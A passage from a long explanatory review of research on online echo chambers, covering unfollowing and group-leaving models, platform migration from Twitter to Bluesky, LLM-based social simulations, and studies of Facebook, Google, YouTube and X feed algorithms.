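Sasahara and colleagues tested three ways for users to find those replacements. Users followed people at random, people whose posts their friends had reposted, or people who had recently posted something they agreed with, as a platform might recommend. All three methods led to similar groups, but the groups formed more than twice as fast with the recommendations. The researchers conclude that selective unfollowing creates the echo chamber, however people choose whom to follow next.

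That is true of the model, but it follows almost directly from the rules. Users only unfollow people who have shown them something they disagree with, so the network can't settle until the ties that expose users to disagreement are gone. Real networks don't settle, because people join, quit, lose interest and start arguing about something else. How far users have separated at any moment therefore depends on how fast they separate, and a recommender that doubles that speed could matter a great deal.

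### How well the model fits Twitter

To test the model, Sasahara and colleagues compared it with retweets about American politics by some 18,000 people in the six weeks before the 2010 midterm elections. These users formed a conservative cluster and a progressive one, with some retweets between them. The model always ends in complete separation, so the researchers stopped it when its network was as segregated as the real one. At that point the simulated network also had a similar proportion of closed triads, sets of three users who are all connected. In both networks, pairs of users tended to be either close in opinion or far apart.

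This is a modest success. The degree of segregation matches because the researchers stopped the simulation when it reached the level in the data, and they chose the tolerance and the strength of influence to fit the data. Almost any process that makes two camps would also make pairs of users either close or far apart. The tolerance of 0.65 is interesting, though, because a user in the exact middle would accept posts from about two thirds of the range of opinion, and the network still split into two camps.

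*Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) adds a recommender to the model that inserts strangers' posts into users' feeds. When influence and unfollowing were about equally strong and the recommender chose posts close to the user's own opinion, the network tended to segregate before opinions diverged. When it chose posts from people who shared contacts with the user, opinions more often diverged first. An analyst who monitored only opinions on a platform that recommends similar opinions would therefore see little wrong until most ties between the opposing sides had gone.

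In runs where the network segregated first, users almost always came to agree eventually if no one reposted anything. With reposting, many of these runs ended in lasting camps, and users unfollowed one another about a third more often. One reason is that a user may unfollow a friend she agrees with because he reposted something she can't accept.

### Groups that people leave

In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling published the best-known model of how people sort themselves into groups. Two kinds of people live on a grid, and anyone with too few neighbours of the same kind moves to an empty square. Even if everyone is content when 30% of their neighbours are like them, the grid ends up highly segregated, because each person who moves away leaves others of the same kind more isolated, and some of them then move too.

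Törnberg (2025), in *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences*, adapts this to online forums and chat groups. He assigns 100 agents at random to 20 groups and gives each agent one of two fixed opinions. At each step, one agent meets ten contacts drawn at random from its group. If the share of contacts with the same opinion is at or below a threshold, the agent moves to another randomly chosen group.

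In an evenly mixed group, each contact is as likely to agree with the agent as to disagree, so the ten meetings have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely outcomes. All ten contacts disagree in just one of these outcomes, so an agent that leaves only when all ten disagree has about a 0.1% chance of leaving. Exactly one contact agrees in ten of the outcomes, since it could be any of the ten. An agent that also leaves in those cases has an 11 in 1,024 chance of leaving, or about 1.1%.

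The agent's behaviour changes from the first kind to the second at a threshold of 10%, and Törnberg finds that the outcome changes abruptly at about the same point. With very low thresholds, the groups stay mixed. At 12% they begin to polarize strongly, and at 20% they quickly sort completely.

An increase from 0.1% to 1.1% can have such a large effect because groups don't stay evenly mixed. The same calculation gives an agent's chance of leaving on any turn when its group leans one way.

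| Share of contacts likely to agree | Leaves only if nobody agrees | Leaves if one person or nobody agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| 20% | 10.7% | 37.6% |

Under the stricter rule in the last column, a member of the minority in a 60–40 group is about 28 times as likely to leave as a member of the majority. Each departure shrinks the minority and makes its remaining members more likely to leave. Those who leave keep moving until they join a group where enough people agree with them. A chance imbalance therefore tends to grow until everyone on one side has left.

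Groups of more tolerant agents are unstable in the same way, but they change too slowly for the simulation to show it. Törnberg ran the model for 100,000 steps, or about 1,000 turns per agent. If a group stayed evenly mixed throughout, a tolerant agent would leave about once and a stricter one about 11 times. Given unlimited time, the tolerant agents would sort themselves too, because a group in which everyone agrees is the only kind that nobody ever leaves. The tipping point therefore depends partly on how long the simulation runs.

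The groups' small size also helps them tip. They average only five members, so an agent's ten contacts must include the same people several times, and groups this small are often lopsided from the start. An agent's four fellow members, if their opinions are random, will split evenly only three times in eight. A forum with thousands of members would start much closer to an even split, and tipping would probably take longer to begin.

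### Does it happen without homophily?

Törnberg's model includes a homophily preference, although the paper's title refers to homogeneity without one. An agent leaves when too few of its contacts agree with it, and his description of this rule mentions "a weak homophily preference". When the required level of agreement is set to zero, no meaningful sorting occurs. In the terms used for friendships, the sorting is choice homophily, which the structure of the groups greatly amplifies.

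The published version, *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (Törnberg, 2026), makes the more careful claim that no agent in the model prefers a homogeneous group. An agent with a threshold of 12%, for example, is satisfied even when eight of its ten contacts disagree with it.

Even the weak preference has a stronger effect than it seems to, because the agents have no memory. An agent that leaves when at most one of its ten contacts in a turn is an ally has about a two-in-three chance of leaving an evenly mixed group within 100 turns, because it has a new chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample each turn. If it judged the group on its last 100 contacts, it would almost never find that only 10% agreed with it, and it would stay. People who have spent months in a forum presumably don't judge it only on their most recent contacts.

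Törnberg doubts that the cascade happens on follower networks such as X. Someone who leaves a group changes its makeup for everyone who stays, but unfollowing an account changes little beyond the user's own feed, so nobody else gains a reason to leave. He concludes that follower networks are unlikely to become more homogeneous than their users want.

In Sasahara and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, a follower network becomes much more uniform than its users demand. The results differ because these users influence each other's opinions, while Törnberg's agents never change their minds. When Sasahara and colleagues also fix opinions, users only drop the people they can't tolerate, and the network becomes about as homogeneous as its users demand. When opinions can change, one user's unfollowing also affects others, because it changes what she thinks and passes on.

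Törnberg also cites Cinelli and colleagues' comparison of Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab as evidence that follower networks are more diverse than platforms made up of groups. The comparison provides little support for this claim, since they found strong sorting on Twitter and could not rule out that Reddit was one large echo chamber.

The 2026 version adds a personalization algorithm, which reduces segregation under some conditions. If the algorithm raises the like-minded share of an agent's contacts in an evenly mixed group from 50% to 60%, the agent's chance of leaving on a given turn falls from 1.1% to 0.2%, according to the table. The agent meets somewhat fewer agents from the other side than it would in the same group without the algorithm, but far more than it would after the groups had sorted. Removing the algorithm could therefore make a platform more segregated.

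To find evidence that people leave in this way, Törnberg analysed r/MensRights, a Reddit forum about men's issues. Users whose language differed more from the forum's typical language were more likely to leave. This fits the model, but unusual language doesn't necessarily mean disagreement. Someone with a passing interest may also write differently from the regulars and leave when they lose interest.

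### From Twitter to Bluesky

Leaving a platform is like leaving a group on a larger scale, and many people left Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. Bluesky, a similar site, grew from three million users when it opened to the public in February 2024 to more than 25.9 million by December, according to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026).

Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem*, examined the news links that people shared on six platforms around the American elections of 2020 and 2024. On Twitter, which had become X by 2024, the proportion of links to left and centre-left outlets fell from 64% to 44%, and the active users shifted to the right. Bluesky's users in 2024 leaned strongly left, while those of Truth Social, Donald Trump's platform, leaned very far right. Together, the 2024 users of X and Bluesky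 had a spread of opinion much like Twitter's in 2020. The researchers also scored how similar the platforms were in which news outlets drew the most engagement, with 1 meaning identical patterns. Twitter in 2020 scored 0.61 when compared with Bluesky in 2024 and 0.48 when compared with X in 2024.

The researchers call this platform sorting, and it produces what they call echo-platforms, sites where most users share an ideology. They also found that people who posted on Twitter in both election cycles had changed little on average, which suggests that the site moved right mainly because different people were posting. But they matched the combined distributions only by eye, and they did not follow individuals from X to Bluesky, so some of the left-leaning users who disappeared from X may have stopped posting rather than moved to Bluesky.

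Törnberg's model would predict this pattern, since each left-leaning user who leaves makes the remaining ones more outnumbered, but other mechanisms would predict it too. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) covers more than 200,000 academics and attributes their moves to Bluesky to contagion, in which people move because their contacts have. If friends tend to share their politics, contagion would sort the platforms politically even if nobody minded being around the other side, which would be induced homophily. Posting about politics helped predict which academics moved, but the researchers couldn't observe ideology, so they couldn't test whether people left because they were outnumbered.

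Some departures have little to do with other users. People may have left Twitter because they disliked Musk or his changes to the site. Platforms also ban users, and *Ideological Fragmentation of the Social Media Ecosystem* (2024) points out that bans often push them towards sites with minimal rules.

Real users who leave a platform also know where they are going, whereas Törnberg's agents pick a new group at random and may have to move several times before they find one that suits them. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) traces communities of users who moved from Twitter to Mastodon and finds that some of them re-formed there, such as a community of German university professors. People who move with their existing contacts can reach a suitable group in one step, so the model's random moves probably understate how quickly platforms can divide.

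### Whether better recommendations can prevent it

Sasahara and colleagues cite a Schelling-type model in which people keep replacing dissimilar contacts with similar ones. The network in this model always fragments, even when a recommender favours mixing. This suggests that a platform may not be able to offset the effects of unfollowing by recommending accounts from the other side.

A recommender that favors opposing views can slow the loss of opposing accounts without stopping it. Suppose a user who supports rent control follows 100 accounts, 50 of which oppose it. Each month she unfollows 4% of the accounts she disagrees with and none of the others, and she replaces them with accounts the platform suggests. If 80% of the suggestions oppose rent control, one replacement in five still agrees with her, so the number of opposing accounts falls by 0.8% a month. It halves in about seven years,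 compared with about three if the platform drew its suggestions equally from both sides.

Suppose she also unfollows 1% of the accounts she agrees with each month, because they post too often or she has lost interest. With the same friendly recommender, the number of opposing accounts stays at 50 indefinitely. With suggestions drawn equally from both sides, it settles at 20. Friendly recommendation can't work if she never unfollows accounts she agrees with, but it can if she sometimes does. The latter seems closer to real life, although the Twitter experiments suggest that she would turn down many of the suggestions.

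Sasahara and colleagues also propose making people less likely to unfollow. A platform could offer a snooze button that hides someone for a while, or warn a user about to unfollow her only source of some kind of information. If such measures halved the reader's unfollowing of opposing accounts to 2% a month, and suggestions were drawn equally from both sides, she would end up following 33 opposing accounts instead of 20.

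Steglich (2018), in *Why echo chambers form and network interventions fail*, studied turnover in a model where any friendship can end. He fitted it to data on 245 pupils from one school, aged 12 or 13 at the start of the study, who had named up to six friends and reported how much they smoked. Friendships changed more than twice as fast as smoking habits. He then simulated the school with friendships fixed, or changing at one, two or three times the observed speed. He also varied the pupils' preference for friends with similar smoking habits, from zero to twice its observed strength, to represent algorithms that weaken or amplify people's existing preferences.

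Faster turnover made circles of friends more uniform when the preference for similar friends was stronger than in the real school, and more mixed when it was weaker. At the pupils' actual strength of preference, the speed of turnover made almost no difference. Steglich tentatively suggests that people offline have reached a delicate balance that even slight amplification could upset. But the result comes from one school, and findings about smoking may not apply to politics.

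He also simulated a campaign that relies on popular pupils to spread a habit. He fixed the smoking behaviour of the most popular 15% and measured how closely the other pupils followed it. They followed it most closely when friendships never changed. Faster turnover and a stronger preference for similar friends both weakened the effect, since pupils who differed from the popular ones could drop them before being influenced much. A platform trying to change people's minds through respected members of their networks might have the same difficulty.

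Steglich calls it a "flawed, incomplete and dangerous conclusion" to blame echo chambers on individuals and play down the algorithms that arrange their choices. His simulations only partly support this view. They represent an algorithm as a change in how strongly people prefer similar friends, so they show what would happen if a platform could halve that preference, but not whether it can.

### Language models as users

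In all of these models, the researcher decides what makes a user leave. In some newer simulations, a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) plays each user. The researcher gives it a description of a person, shows it some posts and asks what that person would do, so nobody has to write a rule for each kind of behaviour.

Richter (2025) reported in a *Science* news article, *Don't blame the algorithms for online polarization*, that echo chambers and extreme voices always emerged in tests with virtual users. Two audits from 2026 give reasons for caution about the claim that they always emerge.

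The first study, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026), simulated 100 users with fixed views on whether to regulate advanced AI. Users couldn't unfollow anyone. In each of 15 rounds, the active users could write a post, repost or reply to a neighbour's post, or do nothing. The researchers measured how much of the interaction was between users on the same side. They ran each version of the simulation 30 times, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 playing the users.

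A slight increase in the homophily of the starting network raised the share of interactions between users on the same side from 46% to 54%. Showing users ten posts at a time instead of five raised it from 54% to 57%, while changing how often they were active had no significant effect. In October, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* that for GPT-5.2, the users' level of activity mattered but the number of posts they saw did not.

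The October audit also compared user descriptions written as bullet points with the same kind of descriptions written as prose. The users simulated by GPT-5.2 chose the same kind of action 99.7% of the time under both formats, but they directed it at the same person only 55% of the time. With prose, they interacted more with the other side, and the correlation between the views of users who interacted fell by 0.19. In the May simulations, the increase in starting homophily, the social cause under study, had changed the same correlation by only 0.15.

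The format had a much smaller effect on this correlation with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and no significant effect with the models from Anthropic and DeepSeek. A researcher who tested only the last two might have concluded that the format did not affect the correlation. Ye and colleagues recommend that researchers vary the wording, the design and the language model before claiming to have found the cause of an echo chamber. Törnberg's agents are much simpler than the language models, but a reader can see exactly why they leave a group and calculate the odds by hand.

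## Who narrows the news on Facebook, Google and X

Simulations can show what would happen if people dropped contacts who disagreed with them, but not how much opposing news real users lose to their choice of friends, a ranking algorithm and their own clicks. Measuring that takes a record of everything a user's friends shared, including articles that never appeared on the user's screen. Facebook keeps such records. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, its researchers Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) used them to follow news stories through all three stages for 10.1 million American users between July 2014 and January 2015.

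All of these users had described their politics on their profiles. The researchers used software to pick out "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, and scored each story by averaging the politics of the people who shared it. If three liberals (−1 each), one moderate (0) and one conservative (+1) shared a story, it scored −0.4. Fox News stories averaged +0.80 and Huffington Post stories −0.65. A story was cross-cutting for a liberal if mostly conservatives shared it, and for a conservative if mostly liberals did. Because the score depends only on who shared a story, a liberal newspaper's report on a Democratic scandal could count as conservative.

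### The loss in a hundred stories

If users had received hard news from random people in the study, 45% of what reached liberals and 40% of what reached conservatives would have been cross-cutting. Of the hard news their friends shared, 23% was cross-cutting for liberals and 34% for conservatives, according to *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015), the researchers' summary for Facebook's website. Both figures are one percentage point higher in the journal article.

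Liberals were then 8% less likely to see a cross-cutting story that a friend had shared than one that suited their politics, and conservatives were 5% less likely. Once a story was on the screen, liberals were 6% less likely to click on it if it was cross-cutting, and conservatives were 17% less likely.

These percentages compare one kind of story with another, so they have to be converted into shares of all stories before they can be compared with the effect of friends. Suppose a liberal's friends share 100 stories, 23 of them cross-cutting, and the feed shows her all of the other 77. It would show her 92% of the 23, or about 21.2, which is 21.6% of the 98.2 stories she sees. (The real feeds showed about a quarter of what friends shared, but that doesn't change the proportions.) Applying the 6% difference in clicks the same way lowers the share to 20.5%.

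| Cross-cutting share of hard news | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 23% | 34% |
| Shown after ranking | 21.6% | 32.9% |
| Clicked | 20.5% | 28.9% |

The calculated shares are within a percentage point of those Bakshy and colleagues published. For liberals, friends account for 22 of the 24.5 percentage points lost, ranking for 1.4 and clicks for 1.1. For conservatives, friends account for 6 of the 11.1 points, ranking for 1.1 and clicks for 4. For both groups, as for the reader who favours rent control, the largest loss comes before ranking.

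The 22 points don't measure how much liberals prefer liberal friends. Bakshy and colleagues note that Facebook friendships mostly come from school, family, work and social activities. Much of this homophily is therefore probably induced, meaning that it reflects the mix of people users meet. Random users are also a demanding baseline, because nobody's friends are a random sample of the country.

One comparison in Facebook's summary makes choice look much more powerful, but much of the gap in clicks would exist even if people had no preference. Among people whose friends had shared at least one cross-cutting story and one from their own side, 96% saw at least one cross-cutting story and 99% saw at least one from their own side, but only 54% and 87% clicked on one. If a person sees seven stories from her own side and three cross-cutting ones, and has a 7% chance of clicking on each, she has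 about a 40% chance of clicking on at least one from her own side and a 20% chance of clicking on at least one cross-cutting story.

### Objections to the Facebook study

In the version of the article that *Science* posted online in May 2015, the researchers wrote that they "conclusively establish" that individual choices limit contact with opposing content more than algorithms do. Critics replied the same day. Hargittai (2015), in *Why doesn’t Science publish important methods info prominently?*, pointed to figures in the appendix. Only 9% of adult American users stated their politics on Facebook, and the researchers could place 46% of those on a scale from liberal to conservative. That left about 4% of users, before the researchers excluded people who logged in on fewer than four days a week.

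In *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), the Facebook researchers answered that the 10.1 million made up 25% of active American adults on the site, not of all adult users. They agreed that people who state their politics publicly are probably more partisan than most. In their sample, people with weaker affiliations had more cross-cutting news at every stage. Ordinary users therefore probably lost less opposing news than the table suggests, though that doesn't settle whether ranking or clicking removed more of it. The version of the original study printed in June dropped "conclusively establish" and limited the claim to "the population under study here".

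All three researchers worked for Facebook, which also paid for the study. They reported that the company had placed no restrictions on it beyond its data policy and ethics review. In Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015), Christian Sandvig compared the study to one in which a tobacco company examines coal miners who smoke and finds that smoking is less dangerous than coal mining. Outsiders couldn't repeat the work without Facebook's cooperation. But the conflict of interest seems to have affected the framing more than the numbers, because the critics based most of their criticism on figures the researchers had published.

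The figures for liberals contradict the headline claim that choice matters more than ranking. Nathan Jurgenson, a critic who worked for the rival company Snapchat, pointed out in The Society Pages that ranking had removed more cross-cutting news for liberals than their choice of what to click had, 8% against 6%. This doesn't show in the averages for the two groups together, where the cross-cutting share falls by one point at ranking and by 3.6 points at clicking, mostly because of what conservatives clicked. The claim holds for liberals only if their choice of friends counts too.

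A story's place in the feed further complicates the comparison. People click less on stories lower down. Sandvig reads the researchers' chart as showing a drop of 10–15% between the top and the 40th place, while a critique in Noema calls the same drop precipitous. Bakshy and colleagues adjusted for this, so their 6% and 17% compare stories in equivalent places. But if the algorithm puts an opposing story 30 places lower and the user still scrolls far enough to see it, any clicks the story loses by being lower are attributed neither to ranking, because the story appeared, nor to choice, because the adjustment removes them. The study may therefore understate the algorithm's effect. However, the loss it attributes to ranking also depends on how far people choose to scroll.

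### When the algorithm learns from clicks

Even perfect measurements would not fully separate the user's responsibility from the algorithm's, because Facebook ranked stories partly by how often a user had clicked on links to particular websites. Her preferences therefore affected her news both through her current clicks and through the effect of her earlier clicks on the ranking.

In the table, 34% of the stories shared by the conservative's friends are cross-cutting, and she ends up with 28.9%. If Facebook gave her a chronological feed and she clicked as before, she would end up with 30%. By that test, ranking is responsible for 1.1 of the 5.1 points she loses. A second test keeps the algorithm but removes her preference for her own side. If the algorithm's tilt came entirely from her clicks, her feed would no longer be tilted, and she would lose nothing at either stage. By this second test,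 her preference is responsible for all 5.1 points.

Both answers are correct, but they add up to 6.2 because each includes the loss from ranking. That loss requires both a preference and an algorithm that acts on it, so neither can be singled out as the cause.

Sandvig objected to the comparison on similar grounds, and Jurgenson added that ranking influences what people post, because they share more of the kinds of posts they see attracting likes. If so, some of the loss in the table's second row may also come from the algorithm. Callum Shaw's results suggest that the effects of ranking can look like sorting by users. He estimated homophily on Facebook from how strongly sharing by one political group predicted what other groups saw. His estimate rose by 117% at the time of an algorithm update, although people are unlikely to have changed their friends that quickly.

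Messing has since conceded, in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (Messing, 2023), that the 2015 claim about individual choices ignored the possible influence of Facebook's friend recommendations and, more broadly, of a site's design on what people do there.

### Facebook again in 2020

González-Bailón and colleagues (2023) answered the objection about the sample in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, which used aggregated data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election. They measured segregation on a scale from 0, where liberals and conservatives get their news from the same places, to 1, where their sources don't overlap. They reported that segregation was higher in the news users saw than in the news they could have seen, and higher still in the news they engaged with.

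In a letter to *Science*, printed with a reply as *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), Messing objected that segregation rose after ranking only when the researchers counted by website. When they counted by individual article, segregation was much higher, but about the same before and after ranking. If liberals and conservatives share different columnists from the same newspaper, a count by website treats the two groups as reading the same source. YouTube causes the same problem on a larger scale because it hosts every kind of politics.

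González-Bailón and her co-author David Lazer replied that the overall figure hides effects in opposite directions. Ranking increased segregation in content from users and pages, but greatly reduced it in content from Facebook groups. It also increased segregation among the people most interested in politics. Messing disputes the size and importance of these differences, but not their existence.

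The reply makes the newer data easier to reconcile with the 2015 study, which covered only news that friends shared. A small tilt towards agreement in friends' posts seems to have persisted, while other parts of the feed offset it. By 2020, however, conservatives saw more liberal news in their feeds than their friends shared, according to Messing. He suspects that Facebook was demoting conservative posts more often for breaking, or nearly breaking, its misinformation rules, which would have widened the range of news that conservatives saw as a side effect.

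### Google's results and what people do with them

Users play a more active part in search because they type the queries that produce the results. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) recruited Americans around the 2018 and 2020 elections to install a browser extension that saved their Google results pages. They collected pages from 276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020, though the final version of the study used 275 and 418, according to Northeastern University. They also recorded which results people followed and which news sites they visited, whether through Google or not.

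The researchers scored each news site from −1 (only Democrats shared it on Twitter) to 1 (only Republicans did). They then compared the average scores of strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in the search results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News results they followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

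The 2020 gap in search results was about as wide as the one between the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*, while the gap in all visits was about as wide as the one between Fox News and the further-right site Breitbart. People's search terms and characteristics such as age largely explained the differences in what Google showed them. Among people who had searched for similar things, strong Republicans still followed more right-leaning sources than independents did, but strong Democrats didn't differ significantly from independents.

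Robertson and colleagues conclude that users' own choices, more than Google's algorithm, lead them to partisan news. The bottom row of the table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it includes visits that began outside Google. If a person reached Breitbart through a link in her Facebook feed, Facebook's algorithm helped to select it. The middle row is a better test, at least for 2020. The researchers took the 2018 clicks from Google's own activity records, which also covered searches made before the extension began saving results.

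Google also had less scope than Facebook to create a filter bubble. Earlier audits found that it returned much the same mainstream national outlets to everyone who entered the same search terms. A social media feed has no search terms, so it depends far more on data about the user.

### Software that watches YouTube like a person

YouTube recommends videos based on what people have watched. Some researchers have tested it with bots that click on whatever it recommends, and found that the recommendations lean to one side. But people who ignored the recommendations might have chosen something even more partisan. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, compared the recommended videos with the ones people choose for themselves.

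They took the viewing histories of 125 users from a large American panel, 93 of whom watched mostly far-right news. For each user, four bots with separate accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same viewing history for all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the user had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top recommendation in the sidebar, one picked from the sidebar at random, and one picked from the homepage at random.

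On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person had watched. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. Another experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results. Subscribing the bots to a far-right viewer's three favourite channels made little difference.

The researchers also tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adapt. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, though a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that recommendations play "if anything, a moderating role". They limit this conclusion to people watching on desktop computers and to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm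 to recommend less borderline content.

The audit shows that a passive viewer would drift towards the centre, but not what the real viewers would have watched without recommendations, because they had recommendations too. If a man picks the one far-right video in a sidebar of 30, the method counts his click as preference, although he might never have found the video without the sidebar. It therefore remains difficult to tell how much of the narrowing comes from the person and how much from the algorithm, even with a design made to separate them.

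### Values and replies on X

The Facebook, Google and YouTube studies test whether platforms give people too much of what they already like. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found a tilt in the other direction on X in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users and recorded the posts from the accounts each one followed. They then examined which of those posts X's algorithm promoted in the ranked "For You" feed.

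A language model labelled the posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature, and participants stated how much each value mattered to them. The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with how common the values were in posts from the accounts they followed. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relationship. The average was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that expressed their own values. But the correlation between people's rankings and how strongly the algorithm promoted each value was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

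These correlations are weak, and they describe the algorithm's selection, not the whole feed. Users mostly follow accounts that suit them, so their feeds may still suit them on balance, though less than a random selection of posts from those accounts would.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are the explanation. The posts that participants liked or reposted tended to match their values. Those they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). People often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, but X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If past actions counted directly, with 27 points for a reply and one for anything else, replies would supply about 66% of the points. The real system uses predictions and has other weights, but the example shows how replies could have the most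 influence on a feed even though they are rare.

The researchers didn't test this mechanism, and their data on participants' own behaviour covered only 961 actions by 149 people. Popularity might explain some of the result instead. The posts that attracted the most engagement across X expressed values closer to Republicans' than to Democrats', so an algorithm that favoured popular posts would suit Democrats less well even if they never replied to anything.

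### An algorithm that also provokes

Other evidence suggests that engagement is a poor guide to what people want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that users slightly preferred the tweets in Twitter's engagement-based feed to those in a chronological one, but not when the tweets were political. The political tweets the algorithm selected tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side.

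An algorithm of this kind doesn't fit the usual account of a filter bubble, in which clicking on agreeable posts brings more of them. Suppose the reader who favours rent control follows a landlord she met through a gardening forum. She never opens the articles he shares, but she replies to argue with him. A system that learned from clicks would rank his posts low in her feed, while one that learned from replies would put them at the top. Her opinions and behaviour are the same in both cases, but the company chooses which behaviour the system learns from.

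Epstein and colleagues measured values, not political sides, so their results don't show that X exposes people to more opposing arguments. A Democrat's feed could fill with furious posts by other Democrats. Even if the feed included more posts from the other side, they might be the ones most likely to start a fight. A count of cross-cutting stories like Facebook's would record such a feed as diverse, but the feed could give members of an echo chamber, in Nguyen's sense, more reasons to distrust outsiders. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* and the experiment described in Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) suggest different answers to the separate question of whether a different feed changes opinions.

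Epstein told Stanford University (2026) that platforms rely on engagement because it is easy to measure. They could use other measures to rank posts. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), researchers let people choose the values they wanted their feeds to promote, then reordered the same posts to match. The new order did not correlate with the engagement-based order.

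## The 2020 Facebook experiment that cut like-minded content

Facebook's 2015 study measured how much opposing news reached people, but not whether a different feed would have changed their opinions. Before the 2020 presidential election, the company, now called Meta, agreed to test this with a team of outside academics. They could alter the feeds of consenting users and analyse data on everyone else. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over what they wrote, and the company agreed not to block any results.

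In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) measured how much of what Americans saw on Facebook came from their own political side, then reduced that share for some users and looked for changes in opinion.

### Half the feed

The researchers used Facebook's own software, which estimates every user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). A friend counted as liberal at 0.4 or below and as conservative at 0.6 or above. Each page or group got the average score of its audience. A post counted as like-minded if its source leaned the same way as the user, whatever the post was about.

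Between late June and late September 2020, the median Facebook user got 50.4% of her content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. The rest came from sources with no clear leaning. Going by those two medians, roughly 77% of the content from sources with a leaning came from the user's own side. Random mixing in an evenly divided population would have produced 50%.

Only about 21% of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources, while 23% got less than a quarter from them. Posts about politics made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed, and news made up 6.7%.

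The study classified the sources of posts rather than the arguments in them. Nyhan told the podcast Reimagining the Internet, in *Facebook scores your politics with a number*, that a hunting page or an organic gardening page may never mention an election and still have an audience that leans one way. The study can therefore count a yoga teacher's timetable as like-minded content for a liberal user. The 50% figure is good evidence of homophily but much weaker evidence of which opinions people encounter. Nyhan also said that the study can't separate what users chose to follow from what the algorithm promoted.

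### Fifty-one fewer posts a day

The researchers recruited 23,377 users through invitations at the top of their feeds. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook showed all content from like-minded friends, Pages and groups lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen half of these users. The researchers demoted this content as much as they could without leaving some people's feeds nearly empty.

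On a typical day, people with the usual feed viewed 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. People in the treatment group viewed 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Cross-cutting posts replaced about 16 of the 51 lost like-minded posts, and posts from sources with no clear leaning replaced about 23. Most people follow few accounts from the other side, so the algorithm had few cross-cutting posts to show instead.

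The researchers had registered eight measures of opinion in advance. One was affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Others covered how extreme people's ideology was, how consistently their positions on issues followed it, and whether they believed claims about the election that suited their party. None of the eight changed detectably. The researchers also found no detectable change in any of 272 comparisons within subgroups, such as strong partisans or people who had seen the most like-minded content beforehand.

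A null result is informative only if the study could have detected an effect. Nyhan and colleagues rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more, in either direction, on all eight measures. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) A change of that size would move someone from the exact middle of the population past about 5% of other people. For affective polarization, the study could have detected a change as small as 0.019 standard deviations, which would move that person past less than 1%.

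Seven of the eight estimates were no larger than 0.03. The eighth, for votes and views of the candidates, was 0.056, indicating more partisan consistency among people who saw less from their own side. It wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests, and it doesn't support the idea that like-minded feeds were keeping people partisan.

These limits apply to cutting like-minded content by a third. Removing all of it would be a change about three times as large, so if effects grow in proportion, the experiment cannot rule out a moderate total effect of up to 0.37 standard deviations. The estimates themselves suggest a much smaller effect, since tripling 0.03 gives only 0.09.

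The change in political content was also modest. In a sister experiment with volunteers recruited in the same way, political posts made up 13.5% of the feed. If that share was the same for every kind of source, the treatment group saw about seven fewer political posts a day from their own side and about two more from the other side. In Coppock's experiments, even a message arguing for one policy usually had only a small effect. Two extra posts a day on various subjects would therefore have to be remarkably persuasive to change how someone feels about a party, particularly in the last weeks of a presidential campaign.

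### Liking what was left

People in the treatment group liked, clicked on and shared fewer like-minded posts in total because they saw fewer. But they were more likely to engage with each one they did see, by 0.13 standard deviations for comments and shares and 0.04 for likes and clicks. Their total engagement with cross-cutting posts rose, but they engaged with a slightly smaller proportion of the ones they saw.

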